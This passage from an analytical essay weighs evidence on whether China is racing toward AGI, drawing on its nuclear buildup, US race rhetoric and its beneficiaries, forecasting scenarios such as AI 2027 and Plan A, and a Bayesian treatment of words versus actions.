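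The explanations matter for AI because they imply different responses to American restraint. If Zhang is right that the extent of China's buildup will depend heavily on which missile defences and other weapons Washington builds, American restraint could lead China to build less. If Zhao is right, restraint would have less effect, because Beijing expects hostility whatever it does and has little faith in reassurance. Zhao still warns that some American countermeasures could worsen China's insecurity. November's meeting between Trump, Xi and Putin does little to show which explanation is right. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits anyway while its arsenal is so much smaller.

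Both accounts place the crucial decisions years before outsiders saw any silos. If Xi decided the size of the force in 2016, the public learned of it about five years later. Chinese specialists knew little more than the public. Shortly before the discovery, senior experts, including military ones, still argued that China's deterrent was largely credible, which implied that modest improvements would be enough. Zhao still finds many top officials and experts uninformed about nuclear strategy, according to Semafor.

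This weakens one of the better arguments that China is not racing to AGI, namely that most of its influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon. The advisers may describe their own views accurately without knowing what Xi has decided. Chips and data centres would show a change of policy more reliably than advisers' statements, though perhaps not quickly.

China had also reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s, but it had kept enough plutonium and enriched uranium to double its nuclear arsenal, and perhaps to reach about 1,000 warheads, if it later decided to expand. If the Chinese government decided to race for AGI, it would have no unused stock of chips on a comparable scale.

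Rivalry with the United States helped end China's nuclear restraint but has not yet had the same effect on its AI policy. In 2026, after years of seeing Washington as its main adversary, Beijing was still keeping out H200 chips. If that lack of urgency comes from doubts about AGI, a striking result from an American laboratory could end China's restraint on AI faster than its nuclear restraint ended, since relations declined slowly before China built its new missile silos.

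### The cases compared

| Case | What outsiders believed | What was true | When it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might be ahead | Only a small research effort after 1942 | To the Allies by late 1944 |
| Missile gap | Up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 or 1962 | About four in 1961 | September 1961; publicly in October |
| Soviet ICBMs after 1965 | The Soviets would not try to match the United States | They overtook it around 1970 | As the silos appeared; Wohlstetter described the pattern in 1974 |
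| Soviet Moon programme | Many people thought there had been no race | A landing programme from 1964 to 1974 | To American intelligence in the 1960s; publicly in 1989 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Western governments suspected a programme but not its size | Perhaps 60,000 employees | From 1989; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| Chinese warheads, 1984 to 2019 | Rapid growth | A small arsenal | As forecast dates passed |
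| Chinese warheads since 2020 | Many experts expected slow growth | An arsenal at least twice as large | Publicly from 2021 |

The table contains more underestimates than overestimates, but this doesn't show which error is more common, because these cases are famous for how badly someone was wrong. A state that held back for good seldom gets as much attention. Sweden, for example, worked on nuclear weapons after the Second World War, stopped in the 1960s and never resumed. The table also leaves out secret programmes that nobody has discovered.

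These seven cases are a small sample, were not chosen at random, and are not independent. Four concern the Soviet Union and two concern China. Some errors may also have caused others, since analysts embarrassed by the missile gap had reason to be more cautious in their estimates of Soviet missiles a few years later.

Most of the cases also concern objects that a satellite could count. Photographs ended the belief in a missile gap because a large missile needs a visible launch site. Satellites can find large AI data centres too, but they can't show what the owners are training there. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. AI is therefore more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden in ordinary-looking laboratories. Outsiders needed a defector to understand its scale, and they waited more than fifteen years for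 one. That is many times longer than the present American lead in AI.

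## Whether arguments for speed overstate China's drive

American officials and executives have warned about China's ambitions in AI since 2017, often while asking for contracts, looser rules or tighter export controls. Their warnings help explain why the race argument sounds like common sense in Washington, so they deserve as much scrutiny as Chinese statements.

### The argument from 2017 to 2026

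*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, traces American fear of losing an AI race to China back to the State Council's 2017 plan. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

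In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the news site MeriTalk. The commission also described the US and China as "neck and neck", but the passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* compares them across emerging technologies in general, so it is not evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

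In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and finds that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. The 2030 date matches the deadline in the State Council's 2017 plan, which was not a deadline for AGI.

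The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". In September 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September, asked about local opposition to data centres (华侨网, *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了*, 2026), he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

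### The case in its holders' terms

The most complete version of the argument for speed, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine", starts from what AI might be able to do. Its supporters expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. Progress would then speed up so much that even a small lead would keep growing, and a follower could never catch up. The leader could use its AI to design new weapons, disable military networks and build missile defences that made nuclear retaliation impossible. It could then disarm its rival with little harm to itself. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

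Supporters of speed don't necessarily want to attack anyone. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States, once it was clearly going to win, promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on superintelligence. Bessent similarly argues that China is willing to discuss AI because the United States is ahead, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). If he is right, an American slowdown would weaken China's reason to negotiate.

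Aschenbrenner's argument for speed does not require China to be racing today. He expected the Communist Party to mobilise once it recognised the importance of AGI, so evidence of Chinese restraint up to 2026 does not refute him. But that condition makes his forecast harder to test, because he could say at any date that it had not yet been met.

### Who promotes the story and who gains

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts American talk of a race with Chinese policy. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). His article with Kristy Loke in The Wire China makes the same contrast, comparing American executives' essays and companies' policy requests with Chinese plans, party journals and safety measures. They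 find that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the story through American politics. Liu based much of the Transformer article on it, and draws there on congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, lobbying campaigns, company submissions, government contracts and officials' previous jobs. Several groups used the story for different purposes:

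- Defence contractors used it to sell military AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and the Pentagon's yearly request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.
- Under President Biden, officials and researchers who thought AGI might come soon used it to argue for export controls on chips.
- Investors and companies close to President Trump have used it against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

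The premise that there is a race with China has supported opposite policies, so it cannot decide between them. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out a similar tension in the US government, which promised to win the race while letting Nvidia resume sales of some chips to China.

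Industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. One of them, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Other executives oppose regulation because, they say, China will not hold its companies back. A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" found critics who thought talk of such a war exaggerated China's abilities and served the interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

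These studies are good evidence of who used the story, but weaker evidence that it changed policy. Palantir, for example, might have won its contracts without it. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington move from favouring regulation to wanting to "beat the Chinese" when he brings up China. His account is first-hand, but he has an interest in believing that he is persuasive.

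### Threat inflation

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder gave a general explanation of why countries exaggerate foreign threats. The groups that profit from an aggressive policy are often small and well organised, and know more about the supposed threat than the public does. Taxpayers share the costs, so few of them have a strong reason to object. The groups also trade favours, which can commit a country to more conflicts than any single group wanted. Before 1914, for example, German industrialists and naval officers got a battle fleet that alarmed Britain, while landowners got grain tariffs that angered Russia. Leaders may eventually believe the stories used to justify such bargains.

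Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance in the AI industry's lobbying. AI companies stand to gain from the race argument, and they know far more than most officials about what their models can do. But building language models gives a company no special knowledge of what Xi Jinping wants. Intelligence agencies should know more than Altman about China's intentions, and an intelligence official dismissed his claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

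A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from making it. American weapons makers stood to gain from warnings about Soviet missiles both in the late 1950s, when the supposed missile gap did not exist, and in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union really was catching up. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning gives listeners little reason to believe either that China is racing or that it isn't.

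Critics of the race argument have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded RAND and CSET, which helped shape Biden's policy of containing Chinese AI. It has funded people on both sides of this dispute, so its funding doesn't show which side is right.

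Sources who don't sell AI are more useful. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement seriously, citing some laboratories' earnings calls. His view is better evidence of ambition in Chinese laboratories than anything in OpenAI's submission, though it concerns companies, not China's leadership.

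### Three claims in one argument

People who say that America must race usually claim that China's drive is strong, that China can catch up, and that whoever develops advanced AI first will gain decisive power. People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of the others. DeepSeek's success in 2025 showed that a Chinese company could approach the frontier, but many Americans took it as proof of the Chinese government's drive.

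| Use of the argument | What its supporters want | Whether it needs a strong Chinese drive |
|---|---|---|
| "We can't slow down because China won't" | No American slowdown | Yes, at least strong enough for China to continue alone |
| OpenAI's 2025 submission | Fewer rules, more data centres | Yes, since it describes a party "determined to overtake us" |
| Aschenbrenner's essay | A huge build-out and tighter security | Only in the future |
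| The commission's proposal | A government AGI programme | No, if being first is decisive |
| Export controls | A weaker Chinese AI industry | No, because they also guard against a change of mind |
| The AI Action Plan | A world that uses American technology | No, because ordinary commercial competition is enough |

The case against an American slowdown depends most on China's drive, but it doesn't require China to race, because a fast follower could also overtake a leader that stopped. Judging the case requires evidence about what Chinese companies would do without an American model to follow, and whether Beijing would stop them. Most American claims that China is racing don't address either question.

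The Action Plan uses "race" in a different sense. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". China does compete hard for customers abroad, so it is in this kind of race. But listeners may mistake evidence of commercial rivalry for evidence of a race to superintelligence. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", so even the administration that published the plan did not agree on the race's goal.

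Abiri grants that the rivalry is real and asks whether abandoning safety rules would help the United States win it. He thinks it would help only if a lead lasted, if rules slowed companies down substantially, and if greater speed made the country safer overall. He doubts that a lead would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But rapid copying also means that a leader who slows down can quickly lose its place, so it weakens the case for racing without showing that stopping is safe.

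His evidence that rules cost little comes mostly from environmental law, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. A duty to report safety tests may be just as cheap. A limit on training larger models would be much more expensive, so this evidence has little bearing on the kind of slowdown that matters most to the race argument.

### Whether being first would be decisive

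A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If a follower is always three months behind and abilities double once a year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If abilities double every month, the leader is eight times as capable. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

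The leader would still have to turn better AI into usable power before the follower caught up. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues emphasise that new ideas have to pass through procurement and production. Three months is very little time to build a missile shield. Cyberattacks depend less on manufacturing, which is why they feature so heavily in these scenarios. But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

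A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. It notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the United States never used it to disarm the Soviet Union. Those who think the first superintelligence would give its owner a lasting lead can answer that the bomb did not improve itself or help its owner stop others from building one. Nobody has tested either view, because no country has had a superintelligence.

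If being first is decisive, an American victory would alarm Beijing as much as a Chinese victory would alarm Bessent. Anyone who uses this claim to justify American speed must therefore also accept that it gives China a motive to race. If being first is not decisive, China has less reason to race, but the United States also has less to fear from coming second.

### When a small chance of a racing rival is enough

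A supporter of racing can concede that China is probably holding back and still argue that, if defeat would be final, even a small chance that China is racing is too great a risk. That argument has force, but it also applies to a small chance of losing control of AI, if that loss would be final.

Suppose a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues assumed, and that this risk is the same whether one country or two take part. Suppose also that a pause by both sides is safe. If only the leader pauses and the rival avoids catastrophe, the rival has a 50 percent chance of gaining decisive power, an outcome the leader considers exactly as bad as catastrophe.

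Racing then ends in disaster 15 percent of the time. Pausing ends in disaster only if the rival races, but in that case the chance is 57.5 percent: 15 percent from catastrophe, and half of the remaining 85 percent from defeat. The leader should race only if the chance of a racing rival is above 0.15 / 0.575, or 26 percent. Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Chance that a surviving racer gains decisive power over a paused leader | Race if the rival is at least this likely to race |
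|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 4% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 50% | 26% |
| 15% | 10% | 64% |

The calculation overstates the case for racing by assuming that a leader who races always wins, but understates it by leaving out the medicines and growth that a pause would delay. A small chance that a rival will race is enough to justify racing only in the top row, where AI would give its owner decisive power but carries just a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. That combination is hard to believe if, as Katzke and Futerman argue, progress fast enough to make a lead decisive would leave little time for safety.

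Some governments might race anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. They compare this temptation to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who sincerely preferred extinction to defeat could take that risk without miscalculating, but few citizens are likely to share that preference.

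### Chinese versions of the argument

Some people in China also describe the contest as one their country must win. In July 2026 Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), called it an existential "knockout game" and warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*). Years earlier, a commentary in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, said that Beijing "must compete to win" even at the risk of unleashing a power it could not control.

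These writers suggest that the story is not purely American, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" allows for few such exceptions. American alarm also began as a reaction to a Chinese government plan. But neither writer speaks for the leadership. Huang published his warning on the social media account of an institute where he is deputy director, and used it to ask for more support for open-source AI and for moving basic research from universities to companies. American lobbyists make the same kind of appeal. Huang also complains that China's research system is too rigid to produce breakthroughs, which implies he thinks Beijing is not yet doing what a race would require.

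Other Chinese writers reject the race framing. *Beyond the AI race*, published on the website of Tsinghua's security studies centre, CISS, calls the question of who is winning "increasingly incomplete" and asks what kind of AI future countries want to build. Two warnings and one dissent are far too few to show which view is more common in China.

### Whether the story makes itself true

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished early on between the risks of such talk and those of an actual race. The fear is that Chinese leaders will hear Americans promise to dominate them, conclude that they have no choice and begin racing. American rhetoric would then have helped create a security dilemma.

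American rhetoric about AI certainly reaches Chinese readers. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 reported Bessent's June speech the next day, under a headline accusing him of talking nonsense. Some evidence suggests that the rhetoric also affects Chinese debate. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 said the opening line of Trump's Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. One participant's remark, passed on by an American researcher, is thin evidence, but it is plausible that officials who want caution lose arguments when their opponents can quote the White House.

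It is harder to show that race talk has changed what Beijing does. After years of it, Chinese leaders were still only "exploring" paths to AGI, and they were keeping out chips that the country's laboratories wanted. That counts against the strong claim that race talk quickly produces a race. A slower effect remains possible, since China's nuclear buildup became visible years after Xi ordered it.

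American actions have probably mattered more than American words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States restricts Chinese AI and China looks for ways to retaliate. Chinese leaders would have noticed the chip controls even if no American official had mentioned a race. Talk of a race may still have contributed indirectly by helping supporters of the controls win the argument in Washington.

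Talk of a race has not prevented all cooperation, either. Two months after saying there would be no day after tomorrow if China won, Bessent announced that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, when Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So far, the belief in a race has more clearly affected what the United States is willing to do than what China has done.

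## How forecasters should weigh words against actions

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a Chinese race to AGI, predicted that the race would start in mid-2026. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the coming years month by month, asking at each step what would plausibly happen next. In their story, China's leader prefers factories to software companies until party hawks convince him that he can't ignore the race to AGI. He then begins to nationalise AI research. Companies share ideas at first, and within a year the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company called "DeepCent".

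| Forecast for mid-2026 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute | About 10 percent of the compute added since 2022, according to Epoch AI |
| Huawei makes chips equal to 800,000 H100s in about a year | Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 880,000 in 2026 |
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | About three months on a common index, closer to six in cyber capabilities |
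| The state begins to nationalise AI research | A state fund bought a stake in DeepSeek |
| One group controls almost half of China's AI compute | DeepSeek had about 1 percent in May |
| One guarded site gets over 80 percent of new chips | Chips still go to many companies and cities |

Kokotajlo and colleagues were close on what China would have, but so far they have been wrong about what its government would do with it. They assumed that a state that was falling behind would concentrate its resources. Beijing instead launched a very large computing network for general use that summer. Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, reported a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres running mostly on Chinese chips. In July officials described what appears to be the same grid as a decades-long project to make computing power as easy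 to use as a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). In October China also set up a state data company, National Data Group, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. These steps centralise infrastructure and data but leave the research with competing companies.

The forecast might be late instead of wrong. Kokotajlo's group graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, events due 15 months after publication would take 23 months, which moves China's awakening to about March 2027. But slower progress on benchmarks need not delay a decision by Xi Jinping by the same proportion, and it will be hard to keep calling the forecast late if nothing has changed by the end of 2027.

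### What forecasting questions measure

Some forecasters doubted the nationalisation early on. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* put its probability at 13 percent in October 2025 and 9 percent in March 2026.

Another question, Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, asks whether China's top leaders will have shown by the end of 2026 that they are convinced AGI is coming. It stood at 40 percent in December 2025, though very few people had traded on it. A "yes" requires China to meet at least three of five criteria clearly:

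| Criterion | Record so far |
|---|---|
| A national AGI goal with a rough date | Not met: the five-year plan only calls for "exploring" paths to AGI |
| Three statements by top leaders that treat AGI as likely and strategically transformative | No clear example among the speeches analysts cite |
| A national AGI programme or body | Not met |
| Official rules specific to the dangers of AGI or similar systems | Arguably met by the documents on loss of control |
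| A huge commitment of state resources with AGI as the stated reason | Not met: officials present the computing grid as a public utility |

China therefore seems to meet one criterion at most, with less than four weeks left. That criterion also doesn't measure drive, because a government that feared AGI and imposed strict rules on it would qualify, even though it might be the least likely to race.

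Other questions are about capability or diplomacy. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gave a 73 percent chance that China would have a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027. A fast follower could achieve that as easily as a racer. Metaculus, a forecasting site, showed a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. An agreement needs both governments to be willing, so the low figure may reflect doubts about Washington as much as about Beijing.

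### A different China in Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the contributors, explains that the group stipulated that America would make wise choices but tried to have China behave as it really would, including by thwarting America when that served China's interests. In Plan A, China accepts a deal because it shares American worries about disruption and possible extinction, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

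In Plan A, the two countries do not trust each other, so they inspect each other's data centres and chip factories. The group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

China is behind in both *AI 2027* and Plan A. In *AI 2027* it responds by pooling its researchers and stealing an American model, while in Plan A it signs an agreement. The main difference is that Washington offers a deal in Plan A. Forecasters who agree about China's position can therefore make opposite forecasts of its behaviour if they disagree about what the United States will do.

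Neither scenario is evidence that China would respond as described. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual members of the group give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. The group also puts the chance of the deal failing or being badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if its writers assume the political change the policy needs. The objection applies mostly to the American side, where the group admits to assuming the change. The group does argue that China would accept, but the argument depends on Chinese leaders believing they are losing. If they expected to catch up, a tie would be less attractive.

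### The experts Thompson asked

Derek Thompson called and emailed a dozen experts on China and AI over two weeks in September 2026. Their answers range between the view that Beijing thinks about AI in an entirely different way and Martin Chorzempa's view that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Chinese leaders care far more about AI than about any other technology. But he said Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, thinks the people building AI in the West are trying to create the future they read about in science fiction as children. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published the same day as Thompson's article, also describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread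 domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, argues that each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has. Americans have plenty of chips and expect software to improve itself very quickly. China has a strong robotics industry, and its scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to emerge slowly from machines that act in the physical world. She warns that neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building. If she is right, an American who looks only for giant data centres could miss a serious Chinese attempt at AGI.

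Chinese companies' views may be changing. Thompson reports a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people. jacquesthibs says Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company with those beliefs might work hard on AGI without thinking it would be catastrophic to come second.

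These experts disagree less than they seem to, because Sheehan mainly describes the leadership and Chorzempa mainly describes the companies. They also rely on many of the same public documents, so their agreement on a point is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent observations would be.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that speakers can make freely and that do not bind them. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Either leader could have endorsed guardrails while planning to race.

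A statement that doesn't bind the speaker can be informative when the speaker benefits from the listener knowing the truth. This is why Beijing's instructions to its own officials are better evidence of its intentions than its remarks to foreigners.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two ways a government can make a message more believable. It can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass it at home if it backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war. The model also implies that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon acknowledged does not fit history.

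Fearon wrote mainly about governments trying to show that they would fight. A government trying to show restraint has a harder task, because spending money may show only that it badly wants to be believed. Its signal has to be harder for a racing state to send than for a state that is holding back.

A signal of restraint becomes less trustworthy as the leader promises more in return for it. Suppose a racing state loses 10 units of value by leaving a batch of training chips unused, while a state that prefers diffusion loses 2. If a reputation for restraint is worth 5 units to each, only the state that prefers diffusion will leave the chips unused. If the reputation is worth 12, perhaps because the United States would stop developing frontier AI in response, the racing state will leave them unused too.

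Beijing's refusal of H200 chips is more convincing as evidence that China is not racing because Washington had not offered to slow down in exchange. If China were racing, it would have gained little by faking indifference. Beijing also does not seem to have intended the refusal as a message.

### What governments pay attention to

Governments do not necessarily look for costly signals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives and interviews to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union, and how the Reagan administration judged the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev.

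She found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on vivid information that fitted what they already believed. After meeting Hitler, Neville Chamberlain thought he could rely on his word. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their meetings, and his impression proved reliable. Intelligence services concentrated on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure. Advisers who saw the same Soviet actions often drew different conclusions.

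Three cases are a small sample, and two of them concern Americans judging the Soviet Union. Still, the same habits would cause trouble with AI. An American president might judge China by his meetings with Xi, while the intelligence agencies count chips and data centres. The number of chips China has is a good measure of what it can do now, but a low number could mean either that China cannot get more or that it does not want more.

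Sebastian Rosato is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers can almost never be confident that another's intentions are benign. Intentions exist in a few people's heads, and everything outsiders can observe, including speeches, ideology, weapons and membership of international bodies, is compatible with both good and bad intentions. Even a correct judgement may not stay correct, because leaders change their minds or are replaced.

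Other scholars, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, disputed Rosato's argument in the same journal. A government can still learn from inconclusive evidence about a rival's intentions if a rival with bad intentions would have been less likely to produce it. Rosato's argument is strongest when the leader has far more to lose than to gain by slowing down. The leader then needs to be nearly certain of its rivals' intentions, and the evidence may never justify that certainty.

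### When actions are weak evidence

A state's action reveals its preference only if the state had a real alternative. The chip shortage leaves China few alternatives to low spending on frontier AI, so its low spending is weak evidence that it has chosen not to race.

A large action can also fit every explanation. A state planning to race might build a $295 billion computing grid so it could later direct the capacity to one laboratory. A state that preferred diffusion might build the grid for hospitals and factories. A state that wanted to race but was short of good chips might build it to get more out of weak ones. The spending therefore barely helps forecasters choose between these explanations. The official description of the grid as a public utility helps a little more, even though it is only words.

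Official statements are useful evidence here because China's government has more freedom over what it says than over what it does. American export controls can stop China from buying a chip, but the State Council can still set a date for AGI. A chip shortage may still influence what officials say, because if China can't build the largest models, they have a reason to insist that applications matter more.

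### A worked example

A forecaster can combine evidence from words and actions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Suppose the forecaster starts by giving a probability of one third to each of three possibilities: the Chinese state is racing, it prefers diffusion, or it would race but lacks the chips.

The forecaster has observed that official statements put applications first and that little computing power goes into frontier models. The forecaster estimates how likely each observation would be under each possibility. Multiplying across each row gives a weight, and dividing each weight by the total of 0.44 gives the result. The numbers are illustrative.

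| Possibility | Start | Application-first statements | Low frontier compute | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Prefers diffusion | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Would race but lacks chips | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 36% |

Low compute greatly reduces the probability of racing, but it doesn't help distinguish diffusion from a shortage because it is equally likely under both. The forecaster favours diffusion over a shortage by 1.5 to 1 entirely because of the official statements. Someone who looked only at compute would put each at 44 percent.

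The results change with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Racing | Prefers diffusion | Lacks chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Racing starts at 60 percent and the others at 20 percent each | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| Low compute has a likelihood of 0.5 if the state is racing | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| A state short of chips also stresses applications (0.9) | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| The state also refuses foreign training chips (0.1, 0.5 and 0.1) | 3% | 86% | 11% |
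| The same refusal, but protecting Chinese chipmakers is a likely motive (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3) | 7% | 67% | 27% |

A forecaster might choose the third row if Qian is right that a Chinese attempt at AGI could rely on robots more than on giant data centres. The last two rows show why an action is more informative when the state had a real alternative. A state held back by a shortage is much less likely to refuse chips it could have had, so a refusal helps distinguish a state that has chosen not to race from one that lacks chips, which low compute could not do. The refusal is weaker evidence if the state may have been protecting its own industry.

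Counting the same evidence repeatedly can make a forecaster overconfident. If the forecaster treated ten application-first statements as independent, their probability of diffusion would rise to 98 percent. But a provincial plan that copies "AI+" adds almost no evidence beyond the national document, because both follow the same instructions.

The three possibilities can also overlap. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lacked compute but that China was also taking a different approach to AI. A state might prefer diffusion now partly because it lacks chips, and want to race once it has them. The example leaves out a secret programme too, and a forecaster who thought one plausible would have to give it its own probability.

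### Observations that would separate the possibilities

The most useful evidence is whatever one possibility makes likely and the others make unlikely. By that standard, and with some guesswork about the order, these are the observations to look for, from most to least telling:

1. **Where additional chips go.** If China gets many more training chips, a state that had been held back by a shortage would give them to one or two frontier laboratories. A state that preferred diffusion would mostly leave them to cloud companies and local users.
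2. **A merger of the leading laboratories, or one site that takes most new chips.** This would be strong evidence of racing. ChinaTalk also names radical centralisation, together with a change in public tone, as a sign that its judgement might need revising. Xi has praised the campaign that gave China its first nuclear weapons and satellite, but has not organised anything similar for AGI.
3. **An enforced limit on training.** If Beijing stopped a leading company from training a larger model until it passed a safety test, a racing state would be giving up far more than one that preferred diffusion. The lack of such a limit is weak evidence, since the United States has none either.
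4. **The response to a specific offer of inspected limits.** Refusal would make racing more likely, although a government might also refuse to protect military secrets. Acceptance would not separate a preference for diffusion from a shortage, because a state that was losing might welcome a tie.
5. **A dated national goal for AGI with money attached.** A budget and deadline would commit officials in a way that "exploring" does not. The goal might still be mainly for prestige.
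6. **Speeches and essays.** A new instruction to officials deserves more weight than a remark to foreigners, and repetition deserves very little.
7. **Benchmark scores.** A racer and a contented follower can both be three months behind.

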